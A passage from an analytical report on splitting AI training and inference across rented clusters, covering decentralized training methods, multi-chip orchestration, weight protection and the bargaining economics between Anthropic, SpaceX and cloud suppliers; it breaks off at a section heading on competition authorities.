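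Agora divides the model into seven groups of layers, and each machine holds only one group. Without compression, a machine would have to pass on 671 megabits of intermediate results for each microbatch, which takes more than 3 seconds over a home connection of 200 megabits per second. Avraham and colleagues designed the model so that these results could be compressed to about a hundredth of that size. Machines with the same layers keep their copies similar by averaging, in the background, a random 5% of the parameters every 20 steps.

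The system produced 4.2 tokens for every trillion operations of peak capacity, which is an impressive result for home and office connections and 63% of the efficiency of an ordinary H100 cluster training a similar model. The model's error was only slightly higher than that of a comparison model that Avraham and colleagues trained on a normal cluster. But the comparison model used the same compression and partial averaging, and it ran for less than half as long. The test therefore shows that unreliable volunteers did little harm, but gives less evidence of how much the compression itself affected learning.

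Pluralis also supplied more of the computing power than the number of volunteers suggests. It ran all 24 machines for the first and last groups of layers, which held about 30% of the pooled computing capacity, and four more in each of the five middle groups. In total it ran 44 machines, while contributors supplied about 60 at any one time. The company decided who could join and which layers they received.

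Agora was not the largest internet run by model size. INTELLECT-1, which Shah and Blier mention, had 10 billion parameters and trained across three continents in 2024. Both are very small by frontier standards. Agora's run took 3.08 × 10²² operations in total. Meta's Llama 3 405B trained on 16,384 H100s for at least 54 days, and at 40% of peak speed this comes to:

16,384 × 989 trillion × 0.4 × 54 days × 86,400 seconds ≈ 3 × 10²⁵ operations

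That is about 1,000 times as much, for a model from 2024. At the speed of the 2026 run, Agora would need more than a century to do that much calculation. It could admit more machines, but Avraham and colleagues chose not to add more to the last group of layers, even though it was delaying the others, because extra copies were more likely to drift apart and slow the learning.

### Why reinforcement learning may be easier to separate

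The methods so far apply mainly to pretraining, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. Developers then improve the model with reinforcement learning, in which it makes many attempts at a task, such as a mathematics problem. A program grades the attempts, and a training cluster adjusts the model's parameters to make successful ones more likely.

The machines that generate attempts do not need to exchange data with each other. Each group of chips needs a recent copy of the model and sends back only the text of its attempts and their grades. If 100,000 attempts have 10,000 tokens each, at four bytes per token, they total 4 gigabytes, which a 100-gigabit-per-second link carries in about a third of a second. A gradient exchange for a trillion-parameter model would involve 500 times as much data.

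The larger transfer goes the other way, when the training cluster sends out new parameters. At one byte per parameter, sending a trillion-parameter model over the same link takes 80 seconds, but the distant machines can keep using the old version in the meantime. Multicast suits this task because every site receives the same data. If one site fails, the training cluster loses some attempts but does not have to stop.

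Attempts from an old version of the model are less useful because they show what the model used to do. Developers can correct for small differences between versions, but large ones can make training unstable. The cluster that adjusts the parameters also needs fast connections, like any other training cluster. Separating the attempts from the updates therefore helps most when generating attempts takes most of the computing, as it does for long tasks with many steps. A developer could then rent scattered inference capacity for the attempts and keep one well-connected cluster for the updates.

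### How much control each method needs

The methods differ as much in who must control the equipment as in how well they have worked.

| Method | Largest test | Result | What one party must control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synchronous training over dedicated links | Frontier models, including Gemini | In regular use at Google | The clusters and the links between them |
| Decoupled DiLoCo | 12 billion parameters in four US regions | Similar scores to ordinary training, in tests up to 9 billion parameters | The training software at every site |
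| GeoPipe | 64 chips at three sites | Steps about 9% shorter than with the standard schedule | The training software and a network that loses no packets |
| ScaleAcross | 82 million parameters on an emulated network | Recovery from a broken link in 0.11 seconds instead of 180 | The switches and network software at both sites |
| Multicast and combining chips | Simulation of nine cities with a 1-gigabyte model | All sites exchange updates in 0.68 seconds | The whole network between the sites |
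| Agora | 8.6 billion parameters over the internet | 63% of an ordinary cluster's efficiency | Admission, and the first and last layers |

Only synchronous training over dedicated links has produced frontier models, and it suits companies such as Google that control their own sites and networks. A tenant renting clusters from several suppliers would find it harder, because it would need fast links between competitors' buildings and cooperation from each owner.

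DiLoCo fits such a tenant better. It tolerates slow links and a mix of chips, and the owners would not have to change their networks. But every site needs a complete copy of the model and a cluster large enough to train it, so a developer could use DiLoCo to join several large clusters but not many small ones. The developer would also have to trust every owner with a copy of its unfinished model.

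## How does a developer run its work on many clusters it does not own?

Most jobs fit inside one cluster, so frontier developers rarely need to split a job across rented sites. Their everyday problem is deciding where to run each job, and moving jobs when machines fail, demand changes or a lease ends.

### From a job description to a running job

Orchestration software takes a job through roughly these steps:

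1. An engineer describes the job: how many chips it needs, how much memory and network speed, which data it reads and whether it can pause.
2. The scheduler compares this description with the free capacity in each cluster and picks one.
3. A compiler translates the model's code into instructions for that cluster's chips.
4. The system copies the data and the model's parameters, also called weights, to storage near the chips.
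5. While the job runs, it regularly saves a checkpoint, a set of files from which it can continue later.
6. If the chips fail or the lease ends, the scheduler finds another cluster and restarts the job from the last checkpoint.

How easily a job can move depends largely on how much data must go with it. The table assumes a connection of 100 gigabits per second and a model with one trillion parameters.

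| What moves | Size | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Weights for inference, at one byte per parameter | 1 terabyte | 80 seconds |
| Training checkpoint, at 14 bytes per parameter | 14 terabytes | 19 minutes |
| 15 trillion tokens of text, at four bytes each | 60 terabytes | 80 minutes |
| A large collection of images and video | 1 petabyte | 22 hours |

The checkpoint is much larger than the finished model because training needs more than the weights. A common setup stores each parameter in 2 bytes, plus 4 bytes each for a more precise copy and two running averages of past gradients.

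Sending a model to another site is often quicker than sending the data. Meta already had to keep copies of its datasets in each region where it trained, according to *Understanding Data Storage and Ingestion for Large-Scale Deep Recommendation Model Training* (2021). The paper predicted that moving terabytes of model instead of petabytes of data would become more important as datasets grew.

Checkpoints also limit the work lost to failures. At Llama 3 405B's rate of one interruption every three hours, a job that saves every 30 minutes loses an average of 15 minutes' work per interruption, or about 8% of the total. Saving every 10 minutes cuts the loss to about 3%, but the job then spends more time writing checkpoints.

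The end of a lease usually comes with more warning, but the job may have to restart on different hardware. If the job saved its checkpoint on 10,000 chips and the new cluster has 6,000, the software must divide the model differently. If the new chips are from another family, the developer also needs code that runs on them and must start writing it well before the lease ends.

### Anthropic's orchestration layer

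Anthropic has told investors that it built a "proprietary orchestration layer" to decide which work runs on which chips across its cloud suppliers. The layer covers Amazon's Trainium, Google's TPUs, and GPUs from Nvidia and AMD, according to Forlini. Anthropic says the layer took "years of significant investment" to build, keeps costs down, and makes the company less dependent on any one supplier.

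This account comes from the company's own prospectus, which was written to sell shares. The range of chips is the easiest part to believe because Anthropic's engineers had described running Claude on Trainium, TPUs and Nvidia GPUs a year earlier. AMD is a newer addition. *AMD to supply Anthropic with 2 gigawatts of Instinct MI450 GPUs* (James, 2026) reported that Anthropic was already using AMD's MI355X and would receive the first gigawatt of MI450s in the first half of 2027. Outsiders cannot easily check how much money the system saves or how often it moves a job.

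Some of Anthropic's work may also be harder to move than the description suggests. When it announced a larger agreement with Amazon, Anthropic called Amazon's cloud its "primary training and cloud provider for mission-critical workloads". Anthropic also owes minimum payments to the three large clouds, so it saves little by leaving their chips idle, although orchestration can put better-suited work on them.

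### Placing four jobs on three clusters

Suppose a developer rents three clusters with about the same total peak speed:

| Cluster | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| New | 40,000 Blackwell chips on one fast network | 100,000 |
| Mixed | 75,000 H100s and 10,000 Blackwell chips on an older network | 100,000 |
| Trainium | 150,000 Trainium2s | About 100,000 |

It has four kinds of work, which together need all 300,000 H100e:

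| Job | H100e needed | Placement | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 100,000 | New | All chips must work in step, so they should be equally fast and well connected |
| Inference | 80,000 | Trainium | The code changes less often than research code, so adapting it is worth the effort |
| Small experiments | 50,000 | Mixed | Each fits on a group of identical chips, and researchers can keep their Nvidia code |
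| Reinforcement-learning attempts | 70,000 | 50,000 on Mixed, 20,000 on Trainium | Separate groups of chips can generate attempts with much the same software as inference |

The 27% inference share is realistic for Anthropic. Downing (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that serving customers took less than a third of the company's compute spending in the first half of 2026.

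The developer has 275,000 chips, but its largest ordinary training run can use only the 40,000 in the new cluster, which make up 15% of its chips and a third of its peak speed. It could start separate runs on the other clusters, but three runs of 100,000 H100e cannot replace one run of 300,000. If it has not adapted its training code to Trainium, it has only 200,000 H100e for any training, and renting more Trainium chips would not change that.

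The best placement of work changes over time. If customers use half as much inference at night, the Trainium cluster has 40,000 H100e to spare, and the developer can run reinforcement-learning attempts on it until morning. Losing the lease on the mixed cluster would be more disruptive. The experiments need Nvidia chips, so the developer would have to pause them or give them half of the new cluster, leaving only the other half for the pretraining run.

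Matching jobs to chips matters even when two clusters have about the same average speed. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (Zhang, Rahman and colleagues, 2026), a paper by engineers at Meta and AMD, compared ten of Meta's recommendation models, which choose posts and advertisements, on equal numbers of Nvidia B200s and AMD MI350Xs. The AMD chips averaged 101% of the B200s' speed, but the figure for individual models ranged from 82% to 130%.

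Suppose each of the two models at those extremes has a speed of 1 on Nvidia chips. Putting the model that runs faster on AMD chips there and the other on Nvidia chips gives a total of 1.30 + 1.00 = 2.30. Swapping them gives 0.82 + 1.00 = 1.82. The better placement gets 26% more work from the same chips.

These jobs used only 8 to 128 GPUs each, so the exact figures may not apply to frontier language models. The comparison also slightly favours AMD, because Meta ran its B200s at 750 watts instead of the usual 1,000.

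### What it costs to use several kinds of chip

The developer can choose between chip families only if its code runs well on each. The hardest parts to adapt are the kernels, small programs that carry out individual operations on a chip. AMD has tools that convert most Nvidia code automatically, but the result may be slow because the chips differ. For example, Nvidia's chips process work in groups of 32 threads, while AMD's use groups of 64.

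One of Meta's converted kernels took about twice as long on the AMD chip as on the B200. An AI agent found that many parts of the chip were updating the same values at once, and rewrote the kernel to add up the results locally first. This cut the kernel's running time from 32 milliseconds to 14 and made the whole model train 25% faster. For another model, all the improvements made training 1.5 times as fast as with directly converted code.

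AI agents are making this work much faster. Zhang and colleagues applied theirs to dozens of kernels, with a success rate above 80% and in about a tenth of the usual development time. Anthropic claims an even larger gain, saying its model did in about three days a task that would otherwise have taken up to 12 months (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude Mythos Preview cut AMD MI355X onboarding*). It made the claim to investors during its share sale, according to the Chinese technology report *NVIDIA护城河被挖！AI自己适配AMD显卡* (快科技, 2026).

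The three days of work brought prompt processing for one internal model to a usable level of performance. Prompt processing is the part of inference in which the model reads the user's input before writing an answer. Training needs more code, because the chips must also run the backward pass and exchange gradients. At an AMD conference in July, Anthropic's Tom Brown had described what may be the same project. According to 李, in *一周末打通AMD全套适配*, an engineer left Claude to adapt a leading model over a weekend on a single rack that AMD supplied, and the model's performance was still improving on Monday.

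Code that runs fast on two kinds of chip may still give slightly different answers on each. Computers round numbers, so the order of a calculation can change the result. For example, bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, has no number between 256 and 258. Adding 1 to 256 gives 257, which the chip rounds back to 256, so adding 1 twice still gives 256. Adding the two 1s together first gives 258. Different chips add numbers in different orders, and a large model performs billions of these additions.

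These differences rarely matter to someone reading a chatbot's answer, but they can make reinforcement learning less stable. The training cluster updates the model using the probability that the model would produce each word of an attempt. If Trainium chips generate the attempts and Nvidia chips run the updates, the two may calculate different probabilities for the same word.

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, from September 2025, describes a rounding problem that reached users. Claude's probabilities were in a 16-bit format, but the compiler for Google's TPUs converted some operations to 32 bits to save time. Parts of the calculation then produced different results for which word was most likely, and the most likely word was sometimes dropped. Engineers had added a workaround in December 2024. When they replaced it in August 2025 with what they thought was a proper fix,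 they exposed a second bug, in a shortcut for finding the most likely words, which gave wrong results only for certain models and batch sizes.

This was one of three faults that made Claude's answers worse that summer. Another was a configuration error on TPU servers that occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third was a routing mistake that sent short requests to servers set up for very long ones, affecting 16% of requests to one model in the worst hour. A company with only one kind of chip could have made the same routing mistake, so it is not evidence against using several kinds.

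The variety of platforms made the faults harder to find and fix. Each fault produced different symptoms at different rates on each platform, so users' complaints did not point to one cause. Engineers deployed the routing fix on 4 September and had finished rolling it out to Anthropic's own service and Google's cloud by 16 September, but they were still working on Amazon's when Anthropic published its account.

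Each additional chip family also requires more testing. A developer with five models, each in two configurations, has ten combinations to test on one chip family and forty on four. Anthropic says that any change to its infrastructure needs careful checks across all platforms. It responded to the faults by adding continuous quality tests on its live systems.

Moving data adds a smaller cost, because cloud companies often charge for data that leaves a region. At an illustrative 2 cents per gigabyte, moving a petabyte costs $20,000, which is trivial for a frontier developer but significant for a university group.

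A lack of skilled engineers is probably the larger obstacle for small teams. SemiAnalysis reported that expert kernel engineers at Amazon and Anthropic wanted to program Trainium's processing cores one or two at a time, while most researchers preferred groups of eight, which Amazon did not plan to support until mid-2026. Perloff reports in *Amazon’s Nvidia Alternative Starts Winning Over AI Developers* that the software has since improved enough for smaller developers to consider moving more work to Trainium.

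### Published schedulers and open tools

Anthropic has not published its system's design, but Meta and Microsoft have described theirs. *MAST* (Choudhury, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes Meta's scheduler for training jobs in data centres around the world. In a public cloud, customers usually choose a region, upload their data there and run the job in the same place. Meta's engineers submit a job without choosing a region, and the scheduler places both the job and its data, according to a summary from the conference organiser, USENIX (2024).

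Meta built MAST because engineers who chose where to run their own jobs often picked the same regions. In the most overloaded region, urgent jobs needed 2.63 GPUs for every one available, according to charithcherry, in *Paper Review*. MAST can relieve such a region by sending whole jobs elsewhere, which is different from splitting one large training run across regions. All 16,000 GPUs that Meta used for Llama 3 were in one data centre, according to *Beyond A Single AI Cluster* (2025).

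Microsoft's scheduler can also move jobs after they start. *Singularity* (2022) describes a service for hundreds of thousands of accelerators that uses spare capacity anywhere in the world for training or inference. When customers need more inference, the scheduler shrinks or pauses training jobs, and paused jobs later resume where they stopped.

Both companies built these systems for fleets they control. A tenant cannot control Amazon's or Google's internal scheduler. Instead, the tenant has to reserve capacity from each supplier, run its own scheduler on top, and handle differences in storage, networks and login systems.

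Small teams can get some of the same functions from free software. Slurm, which many universities use, manages a cluster's job queue. Kubernetes starts programs on a group of machines and restarts them if they fail. SkyPilot, which began at the University of California, Berkeley, comes closest to orchestration across suppliers. The user lists the chips a job needs, and SkyPilot looks for the cheapest available match among the user's cloud accounts. If a cloud company takes the machines back, SkyPilot can restart the job elsewhere.

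| System | Who can use it | What it can move between sites | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAST | Meta | Training data and whole jobs | Running one large synchronous job at distant sites |
| Singularity | Microsoft | Jobs that have already started | Using capacity outside Microsoft's fleet |
| Slurm | Anyone | Usually nothing, since it manages one cluster | Finding capacity elsewhere |
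| SkyPilot | Anyone with cloud accounts | Whole jobs, if they save checkpoints to shared storage | Adapting code to another chip family |

Free software therefore lets a small team search for capacity, but it doesn't create capacity, and it can't supply the kernels and tests that a frontier developer writes for each kind of chip.

### Protecting weights and data on another company's machines

Every cluster that runs a model needs a copy of its weights, and someone who copied them could use the model without paying to train it. Encryption protects the weights in storage and while they travel over a network, provided the tenant keeps the keys. Protecting them during use is harder, because chips normally have to decrypt the weights to calculate with them. On an ordinary rented server, whoever controls the underlying system software could in principle read the decrypted weights from memory.

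A tenant can reduce this risk by renting whole servers and running its own operating system on them. The owner still has physical access and may control the firmware, the low-level software that starts the machine.

Confidential computing offers stronger protection. The processor keeps the job in a protected area of memory that the owner's software cannot read, and the tenant checks it before sending anything secret:

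1. The chip records which firmware and software it has started.
2. It signs that record with a key that the manufacturer built into it.
3. The tenant checks the signature and compares the record with the software it expects.
4. If they match, the tenant sends the key that decrypts the weights.
5. The machine decrypts the weights inside the protected area.

Nvidia has offered confidential computing on its data centre GPUs since the H100. It slows some work because the system must encrypt data travelling between the main processor and the GPUs. Its protection depends on the manufacturer being honest and the hardware having no serious flaws. If Anthropic used it on Nvidia chips at a SpaceX site, the chip maker and the owner would at least be different companies. Google and Amazon design the TPUs and Trainium chips that they rent out, so a signature from the chip's maker would give their tenants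 less independent assurance.

Training data needs the same protection. The tenant can also remove personal information before sending the data, keep the most sensitive data at a site it trusts, and delete the copies when a job ends.

Even with perfect encryption, a cluster's owner could see how many chips the tenant rents, how much power they draw, when they fail and how much data enters and leaves. The owner could often tell training from inference, because a large synchronous training run tends to make power use rise and fall with each step, whereas power use for inference follows customers' daily habits.

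The owner could then estimate the size of a training run. If it saw the new cluster in the example work steadily for 90 days, and guessed that the chips reached 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, it would calculate:

100,000 × 989 trillion × 0.4 × 90 days × 86,400 seconds ≈ 3 × 10²⁶ operations

Meta used about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train Llama 3 405B, so this run would be about eight times as large. The owner could also estimate the model's size from its checkpoints without reading them. If the owner saw the tenant save 14 terabytes at regular intervals and assumed 14 bytes per parameter, it would infer that the model had about one trillion parameters.

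Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that its suppliers may "gain insight" into its business and compute needs that could inform their own competitive strategies, Forlini reports. Using several suppliers gives each a less complete view. But each site that runs Claude needs a copy of the weights, so Anthropic has to protect the weights in more places.

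## Who gains bargaining power when rivals share capacity?

A supplier that can see how much capacity its tenant uses can guess how much the tenant needs it. Whether the supplier can use this to charge a higher rent depends on how easily each side could replace the other.

### How hold-up works

Economists use the term "hold-up" for a situation in which one party to a deal has made an investment that it would lose by leaving, so the other can demand better terms. Those demands can be worth up to what leaving would cost the first party.

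Suppose a developer rents a cluster for $100 million a month and needs the capacity for 12 more months. Another owner offers an equally good cluster at the same rent, but moving would cost $60 million because the developer would have to adapt its code and copy its data again. The current cluster's owner can therefore raise the rent by up to $5 million a month ($60 million ÷ 12) before moving becomes cheaper.

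Time without machines can cost far more than the move itself. If a replacement takes three months to find and the owner can end the lease at once, the developer loses 3 × $80 million in profit plus the $60 million. That is $300 million, so the owner can demand up to $25 million more a month. A notice period helps because the developer can look for a replacement while it still has the old cluster:

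| Time to find a replacement | Largest extra rent with no notice | Largest extra rent with 90 days' notice |
|---|---|---|
| None | $5 million a month | $5 million a month |
| 3 months | $25 million a month | $5 million a month |
| 6 months | $45 million a month | $25 million a month |

Hold-up is the part of the rent that the owner can charge above the market price. If similar clusters now cost $130 million a month everywhere, a rent increase to $130 million is not hold-up, because it only matches the market price.

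The tenant can do the same to an owner that has borrowed to build for it. Say the owner receives $100 million a month and pays $70 million on its loan and $15 million in running costs. If the tenant left, the site would stand empty for two months, and the next tenant would pay only $75 million a month. The owner would collect $750 million over the year instead of $1,200 million, so the current tenant can demand a discount of up to $37.5 million a month. The owner loses money every month if the discount exceeds $15 million, but it would lose more by refusing.

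The owner has to repay the loan whether or not the tenant stays, so the debt does not change which choice is cheaper. But an owner with little cash may not survive two months of loan payments without rent, and a tenant that knows this can bargain harder.

### SpaceX's right to take the capacity back

Both kinds of hold-up are possible between SpaceX and Anthropic, since either can give 90 days' notice on one agreement from January 2027 and on the other from March. Musk wrote in posts before SpaceX's share sale that the deal might end or continue at a lower, equal or higher price, according to Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term*. He also promised Anthropic a "reasonable off-ramp" but said SpaceX might need the capacity back if compute became "super tight", as Parameter's *Musk reveals SpaceX Anthropic compute agreement is short term lease* reports.

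In November the venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya described how SpaceX could use the clause to raise the price. If data centre capacity became scarce, SpaceX could cancel the agreement and offer a new one at two or three times the rent, which Anthropic would have almost no choice but to accept. Musk replied that the clause works both ways, because SpaceX would earn less if compute became plentiful and cheap. IT之家's *马斯克回应SpaceX与Anthropic算力协议* (2026) reports the exchange and adds that Palihapitiya expected newly elected Democratic governors to slow construction. During her campaign, Gina Hinojosa, the governor-elect of Texas, had called for a pause in approving new data centres.

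A threefold increase is hard to believe. Even at double the December fee, Anthropic would owe SpaceX $6.2 billion a month, more than its average monthly revenue of about $5.7 billion in the third quarter. Anthropic would probably give up some of the chips instead of paying that.

Anthropic might still pay double for part of the capacity. In the first half of 2026 it had $16.28 billion of revenue and spent $2.4 billion on serving customers, according to Kahn, or almost $7 of revenue for each dollar spent serving them. Running short of capacity would therefore be expensive. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* lists the options as limiting usage, delaying new customers or buying scarcer and possibly more expensive compute elsewhere. Anthropic could also cut its experiments first and keep its remaining chips for customers, which would protect its revenue for a while but slow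 its next models.

### How much each depends on the other

SpaceX has quickly come to depend on Anthropic. The client that Bloomberg identified as Anthropic supplied 19.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the second quarter and 34.5% in the third, according to Cape Fear Advisors. Stanciuc notes that this client overtook the US government as SpaceX's largest customer.

Anthropic's share of SpaceX's revenue is probably still rising. If SpaceX's other revenue stayed at its third-quarter level and Google paid its full fee, Anthropic's $3.1 billion a month would be about 43% of the total. Musk expects SpaceX's revenue to reach an annual rate of more than $100 billion in December, which would make Anthropic's share at most 37%.

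The original agreement was worth about $15 billion a year, as Cape Fear Advisors notes in *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, while SpaceX's 2025 revenue was $18.7 billion. SpaceX still played down its dependence on the contract when the SEC asked about it before the share sale.

Anthropic is just as exposed. If SpaceX received the $5.0 billion Anthropic spent on short-term compute in the third quarter, about half of Anthropic's compute spending went to a supplier that could soon ask for its chips back.

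Other customers want SpaceX's capacity. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in November that Microsoft would rent capacity from SpaceX if any were available, according to 钛媒体's *Anthropic要跑？*. Musk says Google wants more too. But Google's parent company calls such rented compute "bridging capacity", which suggests Google will need less of it once its own data centres are ready. Only a few companies can rent hundreds of thousands of GPUs at once, and most of them can also build their own sites.

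SpaceX will soon need many more such customers. It had 1.7 gigawatts of capacity at the end of September and plans to have about 13 by the end of 2027. Musk expects to rent out roughly half of that, or 6.5 gigawatts, which is more than three times OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025. Even if SpaceX builds only half of what it plans, losing its largest tenant would leave it with a lot of unrented capacity.

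Anthropic's alternatives should also improve during 2027, as Google, Amazon and AMD deliver capacity it has already ordered. SpaceX therefore seems to have the stronger position when the first notice period opens in January, but Anthropic's should improve later in the year. Delays to new data centres would postpone that shift, or reverse it if they affected Anthropic's other suppliers more than SpaceX.

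### Is either side preparing to leave?

On 11 November, posts on X claimed that Anthropic would not continue the SpaceX contracts past mid-2027. 东方财富网's *Anthropic与SpaceX算力协议据悉难以长久* (2026) traces the claim to a recent meeting between Anthropic executives and investment bank analysts. Anthropic has not confirmed it.

The date is plausible because notice in January and March would end the two agreements in early April and late May. But anyone could have worked that out from the prospectus Anthropic had published two weeks earlier, so the match adds little to the claim's credibility.

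Musk answered that SpaceX would be happy to take the capacity back but expected the opposite. A week later, at a New York Times conference, he said that in the scenario Anthropic considered most likely, it wanted another 10 gigawatts from SpaceX. That would be several times SpaceX's entire computing fleet at the time. The only source for the claim is Musk, whose company sells the capacity and has an interest in showing strong demand. Anthropic can get a better price if SpaceX believes it might leave.

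SpaceX does not seem to be preparing to take back the chips it rents out and use them for Grok. It has been closing some of its own AI projects, and Musk said in August that training Grok might eventually need only about 10% of SpaceX's compute. If SpaceX reaches 13 gigawatts, 10% would be 1.3 gigawatts, so it could train very large models without taking capacity from customers. 凤凰网's *马斯克回应Anthropic或不续租SpaceX算力* (2026) notes that any capacity Anthropic gave up could go to Grok or to other customers.

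The short notice period may have more to do with price. Musk said in October that SpaceX would rather charge rents close to the current market rate than lock them in for years, because he expects compute to become more valuable. The 90-day clause lets SpaceX keep raising its rents if he is right, and lets Anthropic leave if he is wrong.

### When refusing a rival pays

Foreclosure means refusing to supply a rival, or supplying it on worse terms, to weaken it in another market. SpaceX would be engaging in foreclosure if it took chips away from Claude mainly to get more people to use Grok.

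An owner that does this loses the rent. In return, its own AI business gets the chips, and it may win some of the customers who leave the weakened rival. Foreclosure is profitable if:

V + F > R

R is the rent, V is what the owner's AI business would earn from using the chips, and F is what it would earn from customers the rival loses. Electricity and repairs cost about the same either way, so this simple version leaves them out.

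For SpaceX, R is $3.1 billion a month. Suppose a recall cost Anthropic a third of its third-quarter revenue, or $1.9 billion a month, and Grok won 20% of that business. F would be about $0.4 billion a month, so V would have to exceed $2.7 billion. SpaceX's AI lab and the social network X together made about $0.27 billion a month in 2025, a tenth of that amount. Even if Grok won all of the business Anthropic lost, SpaceX would be $1.2 billion a month short before counting what the chips earned in other ways.

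SpaceX currently earns far more by renting to Anthropic than it would gain by cutting it off. Without that capacity, Anthropic might lose customers, but most of them would probably go to OpenAI or Google. SpaceX would lose its rent and frighten its other tenants. Begeek's *Elon Musk change de ton face à Anthropic* (2026) reports that Musk has promised not to sabotage Anthropic, and SpaceX's financial interest makes that promise easier to believe.

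The answer could change if rents fell sharply or Grok became much more popular. It would also change if Musk came to believe that leading in AI would eventually be worth far more than a few years of rent. Some AI companies do seem to be making that bet, which a monthly comparison can't account for.

Google has more to gain from weakening Anthropic than Grok's owner does, because Gemini is a stronger competitor than Grok and could win more of Claude's customers. But Google owns part of Anthropic. If its stake were 10%, each $1 billion of profit Anthropic lost would cost Google $100 million. Weakening Anthropic would also put at risk a contract worth at least $121.3 billion.

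A cloud company can put a rival at a disadvantage without refusing to supply it or breaking their contract. It can give its own lab the newest chips first, or deliver the rival's capacity a few months late. The rival would find it hard to prove that the company did so on purpose.

### Suppliers that are also investors, customers and rivals

In its prospectus, Anthropic calls its relationships with Amazon, Google and Microsoft "multifaceted and complex", according to Forlini, because all three supply it, compete with it, have invested in it and buy its models. It warns that they could "prioritize their own compute needs" and learn about its business from its demand for compute.

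Anthropic's business partners get limited control from their shares. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that "strategic business partners" are the main holders of a class of shares with no voting rights. Amazon's agreement also limits its stake to 12%, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026).

Google and Amazon may gain more influence over Anthropic through the terms of their funding. Rijo found that Google can make $30 billion of funding conditional on Anthropic reaching revenue targets, and that some of Amazon's money depends on how much capacity arrives. In a bad year, Anthropic could lose both revenue and funding just when it most needed to renegotiate its contracts. The public versions of the agreements omit the targets, so outsiders cannot tell how likely this is.

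Anthropic's long contracts weaken its position too. It cannot credibly threaten to leave Amazon while it owes Amazon at least $110 billion. Meanwhile, Kahn reports that about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use, and that many of them can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice. But the contracts also protect Anthropic, because a supplier that has promised capacity until 2036 cannot suddenly double the price.

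Using several suppliers reduces the risk from any one of them. A developer that gets all its compute from one company stops work if that company fails to deliver. If it has four equal suppliers and one fails, it keeps three quarters of its capacity and can move its most important jobs to the remaining suppliers. It can also offer its next contract to whichever supplier treats it best, provided its software runs on all their chips.

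OpenAI's history suggests that developers highly value the freedom to choose new suppliers. Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider until January 2025, when it replaced exclusivity with a right of first refusal, which let it match any rival's offer of new capacity. Microsoft gave up that right in October 2025, in a wider renegotiation in which OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

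Having several suppliers helps much less in a general shortage. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all need compute for their own AI products, so all three might put their own needs first at the same time. Several of Anthropic's suppliers also depend on Nvidia's chips, so a delay at Nvidia would affect them all at once.

### Anthropic Direct and OpenAI's plans

Anthropic leases chips itself through a programme called Anthropic Direct, which is meant to make the company less dependent on its competitors. Outside partners find the land, power and buildings and run the sites. Anthropic began signing these agreements around the end of September 2026 and expects the programme to make up "a growing share" of its compute investment.

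The $125.2 billion of rent, which excludes interest, averages about $25 billion a year. These leases bring Anthropic closer to owning the chips than an ordinary cloud contract does. Anthropic doesn't get the chips through a rival cloud company, so no such company can move its own jobs ahead of Anthropic's.

In exchange, Anthropic takes on more of the risk that demand will fall. In mid-2026, its customers had signed contracts for only about $10.8 billion of future revenue, enough to cover about five months of average rent on these leases. Anthropic would have to find its own tenants for unused chips or use them for research, while a cloud company with thousands of customers could rent them to someone else.

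Anthropic also becomes more dependent on companies that finance chips. Under an agreement that Rijo describes, the chip maker Broadcom will accept up to $42 billion of notes, a form of debt, in place of cash rent for equipment. The notes normally carry 9% interest a year, which Broadcom adds to the debt every quarter. If Anthropic left $1 billion of these notes unpaid for five years, it would owe:

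$1 billion × (1 + 0.09 ÷ 4)²⁰ ≈ $1.56 billion

Notes that Anthropic issues during what the agreement calls a "Breach Period" carry a 13% rate, at which the same debt would grow to about $1.90 billion. Broadcom does not sell a chatbot, so it has less reason than Google to weaken Claude, but as a lender it would have power over Anthropic if Anthropic got into trouble.

OpenAI has made similar plans. When it announced the Stargate data centre project in January 2025, it took responsibility for operations and the Japanese investment company SoftBank for finance. But much of the capacity still comes through other companies. At the first site, in Abilene, Texas, the developer Crusoe built the data centre and Oracle rents the computing capacity to OpenAI. In October 2025, OpenAI also agreed with Broadcom to develop and install 10 gigawatts of OpenAI-designed accelerators by the end of 2029.

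Both companies are moving away from pure renting and trying to gain more control over chips and sites without paying for everything in advance.

### Why neoclouds struggle to borrow

Neoclouds usually borrow to buy their chips and repay the loans from rent, so lenders care a lot about how long a tenant must stay. Suppose a neocloud borrows $5 billion for a site that rents for $150 million a month. A firm five-year contract guarantees $9 billion in rent. If the tenant can leave on 90 days' notice, the guaranteed rent is only $450 million, or 9% of the loan.

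SpaceX can offer such short terms because it has other income and expects to recover its costs quickly. Musk told investors in November that SpaceX was earning $50 billion a year from a $35 billion investment, IT之家 reports. At that rate, it would recover the investment in about eight months, not counting running costs. A neocloud that had to repay its lenders over five years could not safely offer the same terms.

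In October, Musk wrote that debt markets had almost entirely closed to companies without substantial income from outside AI data centres, and he predicted that many of the more than 200 neoclouds would fail or merge. Musk is not a neutral source, because SpaceX competes with these companies, but Stanciuc also reports that lenders are pulling back.

SpaceX has had no such trouble. It arranged about $40 billion of lease financing for its next Nvidia chips in October and raised the amount to $44 billion in November because so many investors wanted to take part, according to 钛媒体. Musk credited the company's investment-grade credit rating and income from rocket launches and the Starlink satellite network.

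In the short term, large tenants gain bargaining power over neoclouds. A neocloud that needs a signed contract to get a loan may accept a low rent from a tenant such as Anthropic, whose promise to pay is worth a lot to the lender. The tenant also takes a risk, because a neocloud that cannot borrow may never deliver the capacity.

If many neoclouds fail, the remaining owners will gain bargaining power, because developers would have fewer alternatives to SpaceX and the large clouds, most of which compete with them. But whoever bought a failed neocloud's chips cheaply could charge lower rents. Palihapitiya predicted in October that there would be more idle capacity in 2027 than the market expected. That would help tenants, but it is hard to reconcile with the shortage in his later warning about SpaceX.

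### What competition authorities have decided

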